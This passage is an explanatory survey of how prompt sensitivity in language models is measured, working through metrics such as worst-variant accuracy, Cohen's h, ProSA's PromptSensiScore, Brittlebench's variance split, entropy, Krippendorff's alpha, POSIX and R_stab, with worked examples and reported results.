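Here A<sub>j</sub> is accuracy on the whole dataset under variant j. If three prompt formats give accuracies of 62%, 70% and 55%, the range is 15 points.

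Running every format on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a search tool that tries formats on small batches of questions and concentrates on the promising ones. It uses half its budget to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 53 tasks, the median range for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points and the largest was 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task.

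Adding variants can widen a range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues used 10 random formats per task in their main analysis and describe the resulting ranges as lower bounds. A range over 10 variants is therefore not comparable to one over 100, even for the same model and questions.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

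A range gives no indication of how good the answers are, because a method that scores 30% under every variant has a range of 0. Worst-variant accuracy keeps that information, but there are two ways to calculate it. One is to find the single variant with the lowest accuracy over the dataset. The other, which Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, adopted, is to take the worst variant of each question separately and then average over the N questions:

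worst = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> Y<sub>ij</sub>

When answers are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a question's minimum score is 1 only if the model answers every variant correctly. In the five-question example, the lowest column accuracy is 40%, but the model answers only the apple question correctly under all three variants, so the worst-variant accuracy is 20%.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the kind of requests that users send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. The score was a win rate rather than an accuracy, with GPT-4 Turbo estimating how likely each reply was to beat a reference reply. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over the eleven wordings, but 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best. Larger Llama-2 models had higher averages, but their scores varied no less between wordings.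 The standard deviation was 13.3 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 16.3 for the one with 13 billion and 15.6 for the one with 70 billion.

The 9.4% is a lower bound that a user would get only if they happened to pick the worst of eleven wordings every time. A tester also can't find the bad wordings on one model and reuse them on another, because they differ from model to model. The three Llama-2 models shared the same worst wording on only about 2% of requests.

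Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use the same calculation for right and wrong answers, and call the result reliable capability. They pair it with maximum capability, the share of questions that the model answers correctly under at least one wording. Maximum capability is 60% in the five-question example. They interpret the gap between the two as knowledge that the model has but doesn't retrieve consistently.

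Some of that gap comes from the number of attempts. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of eleven wordings correctly, it would get all eleven right only 31% of the time. With a 10% chance on each, it would get at least one right 69% of the time. Answers to different wordings are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect. Still, one correct answer in eleven is weak evidence of knowledge, especially on multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed.

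### Cohen's h and changes in both directions

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing PDR with Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. For each question, they compare the original score o with the share p of perturbed variants that the model answers correctly:

h = ψ(p) − ψ(o), where ψ(s) = 2 arcsin(√s)

The function ψ rises from 0 when s is 0 to π when s is 1. Dividing h by π therefore gives a normalized score between −1 and 1, in which negative values are losses. For the fall from 0.8 to 0.1:

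ψ(0.8) = 2.214 and ψ(0.1) = 0.644

h = 0.644 − 2.214 = −1.571

h / π = −0.5

For the rise from 0.1 to 0.8, the subtraction is reversed and the normalized score is +0.5, whereas PDR gave 0.875 for the fall and −7 for the rise. The normalized score also works when the original score is zero. For example, it is +0.5 if the model gets the original wrong and half of the variants right.

The same drop in accuracy can produce different values of h. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 gives −0.295, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives only −0.141. A score that started at 0.8 would have to fall to about 0.36 to give −0.295. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where results vary less by chance and a given difference is easier to detect. This is sensible for judging whether a change is real, but less so for judging how much it affects users, who get 20 more wrong answers per hundred whether accuracy falls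 from 1.0 to 0.8 or from 0.8 to 0.6.

Cohen's h also has conventional labels for effect size. In the normalized form, a value from 0.064 to 0.159 is a small effect, and ±0.5 is a very large one. Statisticians set these thresholds for research in general, so they don't show how much inconsistency a chatbot's users will tolerate.

We can average h over questions with its signs kept, to measure whether perturbations help or hurt overall, or average its absolute values, to measure how much results change. Suppose a model gets one question right originally and then gets four of its five variants right, for a score of −0.295. It gets another question wrong originally and then gets one of five variants right, for a score of +0.295. The signed average is 0 because the loss and the gain cancel, while the average of the absolute values is 0.295.

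Ackerman and colleagues found a consistent gap between the signed and absolute averages across seven models and three datasets. The signed averages ranged from −0.07 to 0, and the absolute averages from 0.04 to 0.18. The choice of average can change which perturbation appears to matter more. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, superficial edits such as typos lowered Llama3-70B's accuracy from 37% to 32%, while paraphrases lowered it to 34%. However, the absolute average was higher for paraphrases (0.15) than for superficial edits (0.12), because paraphrases changed the results more but more of their effects cancelled out.

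### How flips disappear from an average

This cancelling follows from simple bookkeeping. If a tester compares N original questions with one perturbed copy of each, then

N × (A<sub>perturbed</sub> − A<sub>original</sub>) = repairs − breaks

A break is a flip from right to wrong, and a repair is a flip from wrong to right. The change in the number of correct answers equals repairs minus breaks. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that process images, includes this identity, but it holds for any test with right and wrong answers. If a typo breaks 12 answers out of 100 and repairs 12 others, accuracy doesn't change, although 24 answers flipped.

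In real tests, accuracy has stayed almost the same while many individual answers changed. Tran reports that one word-level perturbation had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its majority result across all the wordings. On a sample of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% by both methods. The two results differed on 9.7% of the problems, so about 5% must have gone from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right.

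The most extreme case in the study was a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its accuracy was the same by both methods, but the results differed on 23.1% of the questions. These differences may not all be flips, because answers in this dataset could also be graded "not attempted". A change from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a difference but doesn't affect accuracy.

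A flip between two single answers may also be chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with this by answering each question 20 times with and 20 times without a perturbation, and comparing the two success rates. The perturbation was a long run of made-up words before the question, about 10,000 tokens, which is hardly a small change but contains nothing relevant. Their instability score is the average absolute change in success rate:

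instability = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> |Δ<sub>i</sub>|

Chance alone would make this score positive, because absolute values can't cancel each other out. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues resampled the answers given without the added text to estimate how large the score would be if that text had no effect. They then subtracted this estimate from the score.

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but its instability was 4.3 points. On the 10% of questions where the added text did the most harm, its success rate fell by an average of 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with a net change of +0.3 points, an instability of 2.4 points and an average fall of 10.0 points on its worst 10% of questions. These figures also need to be read alongside the original accuracy. GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a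 set of very hard questions, but it originally answered just 3.8% of them correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Different models were unstable on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in success rate had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models, so a tester can't fix the instability by removing a common set of fragile questions.

### ProSA's pairwise score

Accuracy drop, PDR and Cohen's h all compare perturbed variants with an original. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, instead compare every variant with every other. For a question with n variants, their score is the average difference over all pairs:

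S = Σ<sub>i<j</sub> |Y<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>j</sub>| / C(n,2)

C(n,2) is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Averaging S over all the questions gives the PromptSensiScore, or PSS.

When each Y is 1 for right or 0 for wrong, the sum has a simple form. Two right answers differ by 0, as do two wrong ones, while a right answer and a wrong one differ by 1. If the model answers k of the n variants correctly, each of the k right answers forms a mixed pair with each of the n − k wrong ones. There are k(n − k) mixed pairs, so

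S = k(n − k) / C(n,2)

The score for a question is the chance that two randomly chosen variants of it get different marks. Zhuo and colleagues used 12 prompts per question, which form 66 pairs. If a model gets 11 right and 1 wrong, its score is 11 × 1 / 66 = 0.17. An even split gives 6 × 6 / 66 = 0.55, the highest possible value with 12 prompts. If all 12 are right or all 12 are wrong, the score is 0.

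The formula also works for graded replies. If a judge scores three replies 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the pairwise differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and S is 0.33.

As a rule of thumb, Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, though they note that some tasks need more robustness than others. A PSS of 0.1 could mean either that a model fails one of 12 prompts on 60% of questions or that it fails half the prompts on 18% of questions, with consistent results on the rest in both cases. Accuracy also affects how easily a model meets the threshold. With 12 prompts, any model whose average accuracy is above about 95% must have a PSS below 0.1, because it gives too few wrong answers for many pairs of prompts to differ in correctness.

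The study tested eight open models on four datasets, using 12 templates that included plain requests, role-playing and emotional appeals. Sensitivity depended heavily on the task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but it was the most sensitive of the eight on math problems.

### Brittlebench's division of the variance

A PSS shows how often marks differ within questions, but not how much of the overall variation in marks this accounts for. Some questions are simply harder than others, and that also produces a mixture of right and wrong. Romanou and colleagues separate the two sources by dividing the variance of the marks into a question part and a prompt part:

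Var(Y) = V<sub>question</sub> + V<sub>prompt</sub>

Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of variants of question i that the model answers correctly. The variance of the marks within that question is p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), which is 0 when all the marks agree and largest when they split evenly. V<sub>prompt</sub> is the average of this quantity over all questions, and V<sub>question</sub> is the variance of the p<sub>i</sub> themselves. The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total:

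brittleness = V<sub>prompt</sub> / (V<sub>question</sub> + V<sub>prompt</sub>)

In the five-question example, the shares of correct answers are 1/3, 1, 2/3, 0 and 0. The derivative and tennis-ball questions each have a variance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, and the other three have a variance of 0. V<sub>prompt</sub> is the average of these variances, 0.444 / 5 = 0.089. The variance of the five shares is 0.151, so the total variance is 0.240 and brittleness is 0.089 / 0.240, or 37%. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up V<sub>prompt</sub> and the total variance separately across benchmarks, then divide the first sum by the second.

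The prompt part contains the same information as ProSA's score. With n variants per question, V<sub>prompt</sub> equals PSS × (n − 1) / 2n, which in the example is 0.267 × 2 / 6 = 0.089. Brittleness divides V<sub>prompt</sub> by total variance, which can change the result considerably. Total variance equals A(1 − A), where A is the average accuracy over all variants, so it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose two models both have a V<sub>prompt</sub> of 0.02, but one has an accuracy of 50% and the other 95%. The first model's brittleness is 0.02 / 0.25 = 8%, and the second's is 0.02 / 0.0475 = 42%. Their marks vary equally within questions, but the more accurate model looks five times as brittle because it has much less variation from other sources.

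### What Brittlebench found

In the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC and GPQA (school and graduate science), TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA (logic). They also ran two of the open-weight models on GSM8K and HumanEval. The multiple-choice instructions let models reason before answering, so the main results don't represent direct prompting.

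The four groups of perturbations are word-level changes, padding, paraphrasing, and augmentation, which adds material such as a persona. The table shows how many percentage points average accuracy drops under the most harmful perturbation in each group when the prompt contains no solved examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
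| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

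Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and the larger models had no clear advantage. Padding had a much less even effect, lowering accuracy by under 2 points for the commercial models and by 5 to 22 points for the open ones. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and it raised the average accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the machine-written paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

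The word-level group had more chances to produce a bad worst case, because it contains six perturbations and each of the other groups has three. The drops also vary considerably between benchmarks. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval for the word-level drop of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. The difference between the two models' word-level drops is well within this uncertainty.

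A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbouring models. Rank correlation shows the size of these changes better. It is 1 for identical rankings and would be 0.94 after one such swap. Without solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, but line breaks around the prompt reordered the models substantially, with an average correlation of 0.63.

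The prompt part made up about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, since they include random variation. The prompt part exceeded half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions dominated on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares to saturation, arguing that if many models know the material about equally well, they differ mainly in their sensitivity to the prompt.

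Guessing could also produce a high brittleness score, particularly on GPQA, whose questions are very difficult. If a model guessed anew for every prompt variant, each question would get a similar mix of right and wrong answers. Nearly all the variance would then be within questions, and the brittleness score would approach 100%, even though the wording didn't affect the guesses. On a hard benchmark, a tester therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects guessing or sensitivity to wording without also repeating each prompt unchanged.

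The tests with open-ended answers produced larger and more erratic changes. On HumanEval, word-level perturbations reduced Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied split words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was sound. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3-70B from 53.8% to 65.6%. In a separate test on MMLU, applying two perturbations in sequence lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on their order.

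The brittleness score also depends on the choice of perturbations, because harsher edits flip more marks and enlarge the prompt part. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the scores as comparable between models tested with the same perturbations, not as fixed properties of a model. The scores also don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, as on the keystroke question.

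## How is stability measured by comparing outputs with one another?

On the keystroke question in the first section, the model gave three different wrong totals. Every correctness-based score counts these answers as equally wrong, while output-based scores reflect the differences between them. Output-based scores also suit tasks that have no answer key, such as labelling thousands of social-media posts.

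Suppose a tester asks a model ten variants of one multiple-choice question, and the model answers A eight times and B twice. The scores below describe this result quite differently.

### Counting matching answers

The strictest score is the share of questions on which all the variants agree:

all-agree = questions with the same answer under every variant / all questions

The question above contributes 0, as it would if the answers had split evenly between A and B. As with worst-variant accuracy, adding variants can lower the score but never raise it.

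The tester must also decide what counts as the same answer. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) describes two all-agree scores from earlier work by Atil and colleagues, one for the raw output and one for the answer extracted from it. Two chains of thought that both end in A will rarely match word for word, while two direct answers may each be just the letter. Comparing raw outputs would therefore make chain-of-thought prompting look unstable simply because it produces more text.

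Pairwise agreement gives partial credit. It is the share of pairs of variants with matching answers:

agreement = Σ<sub>k</sub> C(n<sub>k</sub>, 2) / C(n, 2)

Here n is the number of variants and n<sub>k</sub> is the number with answer k. The eight As form 28 matching pairs and the two Bs form one, out of 45 pairs, so the agreement is 29/45, or 0.64. This estimates the chance that two randomly chosen variants get the same answer, so it doesn't systematically fall as the tester adds variants.

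ProSA's score similarly counts mismatched pairs, but it compares whether each answer was marked right or wrong. If A or B is correct, the score is 16/45, which is 1 minus 29/45. If C is correct, all ten answers are marked wrong and the score is 0, even though the model still switches between A and B.

### Entropy and the choice of denominator

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

H = −Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

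With shares p<sub>k</sub> of 0.8 and 0.2, H is 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all the answers matched and 1 if they split evenly between two options. Entropy is more sensitive than pairwise agreement to how varied the minority answers are. If the model had answered A eight times, B once and C once, pairwise agreement would barely change, from 29/45 to 28/45, but entropy would rise from 0.72 to 0.92 bits.

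To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, testers divide it by the largest value it could take. There are at least three candidates for that value:

| Divide by the logarithm of | Reason | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | two different answers appeared | 0.72 |
| 4 | the question has four options | 0.36 |
| 10 | ten variants could produce ten different answers | 0.22 |

The same ten answers can look very unstable or fairly stable, depending on how their entropy is normalized. Normalizing by the number of distinct answers that appeared is the worst choice, because an even split between two answers and ten different answers would both score 1. The number of options suits multiple-choice questions, and the number of prompt variants suits open questions with short answers. A normalized entropy means little unless the study states its denominator.

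Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use normalized entropy for classification tasks and call it sensitivity. They gave four models 30 wordings of each instruction and divided the entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes. One task was to sort questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person or a number. Ranking the questions by sensitivity, which requires no correct answers, showed that the ten highest for Llama-3-70B all asked for a date. The team then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates count as numbers. On a question about the Hindenburg crash, sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.08, and the number of wordings that led to the right class rose from 17 to 29 out of 30.

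The denominator is uncertain even for this task. The task has six classes, but Errica and colleagues add a seventh for invalid replies, and their figures fit division by the logarithm of 7. They report a sensitivity of 0.20 for a question that the model classified correctly under 27 of 30 wordings. Dividing by the logarithm of 6 would give 0.18, 0.22 or 0.24, depending on how the other three answers split.

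The same team also defines consistency, which compares the spread of answers for two different items of the same class and therefore needs the correct labels. Consistency is not the opposite of their sensitivity measure. The correlation between the two was −0.03 across their results, excluding cases with almost no sensitivity.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

Two prompts can agree often just because one answer is common. If each prompt labels 95% of posts "not populist" and picks the other 5% at random, the two will still agree on about 90% of the posts. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, correct for this with Krippendorff's α, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether human coders agree. They treat each wording of the prompt as a coder:

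α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance, the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels across items. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Barrie and colleagues call the result the Prompt Stability Score (PSS). ProSA's score is also abbreviated PSS, but a higher ProSA score means less stability.

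The statistic needs many items. On a single question with eight As and two Bs, both D<sub>o</sub> and D<sub>e</sub> are 16/45, so α is 0, and any other split on a single question also gives 0. Suppose instead that there are ten questions, each with an eight-to-two split. If A is the majority answer on five of them and B on the other five, the labels are half A and half B, D<sub>e</sub> is 0.505, and α is 1 − 0.356 / 0.505 = 0.30. If A is the majority answer on all ten, D<sub>e</sub> is only 0.323 and α is −0.10. Pairwise agreement is 29/45 in both cases, but in the second, every question gets the same mixture of answers, so the answers can't be used to tell the questions apart.

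The formula for α in the appendix to the May 2026 version of the paper leaves out a factor of 1/(number of coders − 1) from D<sub>o</sub>, which would make the disagreement nine times too large with ten prompts. When calculating α by hand, it is safer to take the formula from a statistics text.

Barrie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 12 labelling tasks with up to 500 items each, such as identifying a US senator's party from a tweet or the main concern in a survey response. A paraphrasing model produced ten versions of the prompt at each of 25 settings, ranging from close to very loose paraphrases. The researchers also ran the original prompt 30 times to measure agreement without rewording. Their rough target was an α of about 0.8, a convention from research with human coders. Most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same, but seven of the twelve fell below 0.8 or fluctuated substantially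 even with fairly close paraphrases.

The score is computed only from the labels, so it works with any model, but the labels have to be valid. In the survey task, many low scores came from replies in the wrong format, and agreement improved sharply once the team removed them. Removing such replies did little in a task where the model predicted a person's vote from a profile without political information, because the instability came from the task itself.

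### Comparing free text

Free text rarely repeats exactly, so testers need a measure of how similar two texts are. One option is word overlap. Thureck and colleagues compared programs written by GPT-4o using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared sequence / total words in both texts

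Suppose a model's original reply is "The patient should take 5 mg daily", and two variants of the prompt produce these replies:

| Reply to the variant | Identical wording? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient should take 50 mg daily" | no | 0.86 |
| "A daily dose of 5 mg is advised" | no | 0.27 |

Requiring identical wording is too strict because it rejects the harmless rewording as well as the tenfold overdose. ROUGE-L is worse here because it scores the overdose as much more similar to the original than the rewording is.

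Embedding similarity tries to compare meaning instead. A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For embeddings u and v, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = u · v / (|u| |v|)

A stability score averages this over all pairs of outputs. It handles the reworded dose better than ROUGE-L, but it can still miss a changed number or a negation. For example, "No sign of infection" and "signs of infection" share a topic and most of their words. One such change in a page of text may barely affect the average.

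Strict and lenient measures can give very different results, as a study of clinical notes shows. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) took 112 role-played consultations and had 12 models each write ten notes per consultation, using the same prompt and with randomness set as low as possible. Their consistency rate is pairwise agreement on the exact text, and their semantic consistency is BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. They also used BERTScore to compare each note with one written by an expert. The table gives median results, as percentages, for six of the models.

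| Model | Consistency rate | Semantic consistency | Similarity to expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 80 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36 | 98.4 | 83.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 96.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 97.5 | 87.0 |

Across all 12 models, the consistency rate ranged from 0% to 100%, but semantic consistency never fell below 96%. Carandang and colleagues conclude that the models expressed the same meaning in different words and suggest that semantic consistency alone may be enough to measure stability.

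That is too generous for medical notes. Notes written by a model and a human expert already score between 80 and 87 against each other, so the useful part of the scale is narrow and a score of 96 is less impressive than it looks. Medians can also hide a bad note. If nine of ten notes are identical and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs match, which gives a consistency rate of 80%. If the semantic score for each consultation is the median over its pairs, as the published procedure indicates, it would be 100 whatever the odd note contained. Testers who care about doses or diagnoses should compare them separately.

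The study repeated an unchanged prompt, so it measured variation between runs, not robustness to changes in the prompt. The same two measures would apply to notes generated from reworded prompts.

### Using the model's probabilities

A model may give the same answer to two variants of a prompt but assign it a much lower probability for one of them. Comparing the answers can't reveal this, so some scores use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

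Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure how much the probability of a response changes when another variant replaces the prompt that produced it. For N variants x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub> with responses y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>N</sub>, the sensitivity on one question is

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> (1 / L<sub>j</sub>) × |log [P(y<sub>j</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) / P(y<sub>j</sub> | x<sub>j</sub>)]|

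P(y<sub>j</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability of response j given prompt i, and L<sub>j</sub> is its length in tokens. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. A value of 0 means that changing the prompt makes no difference, and POSIX has no upper limit.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a score called R<sub>stab</sub>. It compares all the possible next tokens at each step, not just the one in the response. The tester fixes a reference response to the original prompt, usually the model's own, and feeds it to the model token by token, once after the original prompt x and once after a perturbed prompt x′. At each step t, the tester compares the two sets of next-token probabilities, p<sub>t</sub> and p′<sub>t</sub>:

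D(x, x′) = (1/T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> JS(p<sub>t</sub>, p′<sub>t</sub>)

R<sub>stab</sub> = average over x of [1 − max<sub>x′</sub> D(x, x′)]

T is the number of tokens in the reference response. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the most damaging perturbation of each prompt counts. In theory, the maximum covers every perturbation up to a chosen size, but a tester can try only some of them, so a measured value may overstate stability.

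An invented example with one-token answers shows how the two scores behave. Given the original prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to answer A and 0.2 to answer B. The columns show two rewordings, each compared separately with the original.

| | A at 0.6, B at 0.4 | A at 0.4, B at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | A, unchanged | B, changed |
| ψ (natural logarithm) | 0.29 | 0.90 |
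| 1 − JS | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Both scores reflect the loss of confidence in the first column, which comparing answers would miss. In the second column, the model changes its answer, but the JS-based score is still 0.88. For discrete answers, Maloyan defines a separate score, R<sub>class</sub>, which is 0 for a question if any permitted perturbation changes the answer and 1 otherwise.

Averaging over tokens can also hide important changes in long outputs. If a perturbation completely changes the model's prediction for one token in a 100-token reply and leaves the rest unchanged, D is 0.01 and the reply scores 0.99, even if that token states the dose. POSIX also divides by length, so for a chain of thought, both scores would mostly reflect the wording of the reasoning, because the final answer is only a token or two.

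These scores require more access to the model than the others. POSIX needs the probability of a response the tester chooses, and R<sub>stab</sub> needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step. Testers can get both from open-weight models but not from a chat service that returns only text. POSIX also takes a lot of computation because the tester must score every response under every prompt, which comes to 441 scores per question with the 21 variants that Chatterjee and colleagues used.

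POSIX results are easiest to read as ratios. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B had a POSIX of 0.083 for spelling errors and 1.12 for changes of template. Exponentiating these values shows that a spelling error typically changed the probability of each token by a factor of about 1.09, and a new template by a factor of about 3. However, the models generated five tokens per question, most of which are not the answer letter, so the high score for templates may partly reflect changes in how the model laid out its reply.

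In *How Stable is the Next Token?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose the Token Constraint Bound, which measures how far a model's internal state can move before its top prediction for the next token changes significantly. Computing it requires access to that internal state.

### Do the measures agree?

Measures of stability tend to correlate, but they often give conflicting results for particular models or perturbations. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ψ rose with the number of different responses and with their entropy, and fell as the responses became more similar in meaning. This is reassuring, but it is only modest evidence because they designed the index to reflect those properties.

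A test on 50 open models gives a similar picture. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break down a model's score for the correct answer into the effects of combinations of words, which they call interactions. To find these effects, they mask different sets of words and record how the score changes. Their measure is the average relative change in an interaction's effect I when template T′ replaces template T:

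change = |I(T) − I(T′)| / [(|I(T)| + |I(T′)|) / 2]

The average covers only interactions with a substantial effect. The change ranges from 0, if the effect stays the same, to 2, if it reverses. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the combination "lay, eggs" had nearly the same effect under two templates (0.62 and 0.61), but the effect of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

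Models with more stable interactions also tended to have higher all-agree scores. Yet in the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the substantial interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, meaning that their effect reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. It is less clear whether this matters to users, because a correlation across models doesn't establish that a question with unstable interactions is more likely to get a different answer under the next template. Unlike all-agree scores and POSIX, the interaction measure also needs an answer key, because it uses the probability of the correct answer.

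Qin and colleagues and Chatterjee and colleagues partly disagree about whether instruction training makes models less sensitive. Qin and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were almost always less sensitive than their base models, including on paraphrased open-ended requests. Chatterjee and colleagues found mostly the same for template changes on multiple-choice questions. But for paraphrased open-ended requests, POSIX was higher for the instruction-trained version in all four of their pairs, rising for example from 0.25 to 0.66 for Llama-2-7B. The two studies used different models, datasets and measures. Instruction training may concentrate a model's probability on fewer wordings, which would raise POSIX whenever two prompts lead to different phrasing, even if the content is the same.

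Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, found that two measures moved in opposite directions on the same texts. They corrupted text for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured how much its output changed and how improbable the text was under the model (its negative log-likelihood). As the share of randomly replaced characters rose from 30% to 50%, the change in output grew from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.2 to 6.7, which made the heavier damage look milder. At 30%, replacing random tokens and replacing random words changed the output about equally (0.58 and 0.57), but the negative log-likelihoods were 8.6 and 7.4. Damage this heavy doesn't preserve meaning, so these results are evidence about the measures, not about robustness to small changes.

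Combining measures into a single score can conceal such disagreements. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, on questions with five kinds of perturbation. Their robustness score was

0.3 × (1 − drop in exact-match accuracy) + 0.3 × (1 − drop in reasoning accuracy) + 0.2 × similarity of meaning + 0.2 × similarity of reasoning

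The score stayed between 0.73 and 0.74 for all five perturbations, while similarity of meaning was only about 0.30 to 0.37. Most of this gap comes from the formula, although Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as apparent robustness that masks brittle understanding. The model matched the expected answer exactly on only 1.1% of the original questions, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. Its reasoning accuracy also barely changed. The two accuracy terms therefore contributed about 0.60 to every score. A model that got everything wrong before and after the perturbation would receive the same 0.60 from these terms, however much its outputs differed.

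The choice of score should therefore depend on the kind of output and on what the tester wants to know.

| Score | Access needed | Suitable output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-agree | answers | multiple choice, numbers, labels | On how many questions does the answer never change? |
| Pairwise agreement | answers | multiple choice, numbers, labels | How likely are two variants to get the same answer? |
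| Normalized entropy | answers | labels from a fixed list | Which items get the widest spread of answers? |
| Prompt Stability Score | labels for many items | text annotation | Do different wordings agree more than chance would produce? |
| ROUGE-L | output text | code, text in a fixed format | Does the wording stay the same? |
| Embedding similarity | output text and an embedding model | summaries, notes, explanations | Does the general content stay the same? |
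| POSIX | probabilities of chosen responses | short answers or free text from open models | How much does the prompt affect the probability of a given response? |
| R<sub>stab</sub> | probabilities of all next tokens | free text from open models | How far does the worst perturbation shift the model's predictions? |
| Interaction-based measure | probability of the correct answer with words masked | short questions with known answers | Do the same combinations of words still drive the answer? |

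## When does a stability score reward wrong answers?

A prompting method that answers B to every multiple-choice question, under every wording, gets 25% right on a test with four options and evenly spread correct answers. Its answers never change, so its all-agree score is 100%, its pairwise agreement is 1 and its entropy is 0. If the model also assigns B the same probability every time, its POSIX and R<sub>stab</sub> scores are perfect too.

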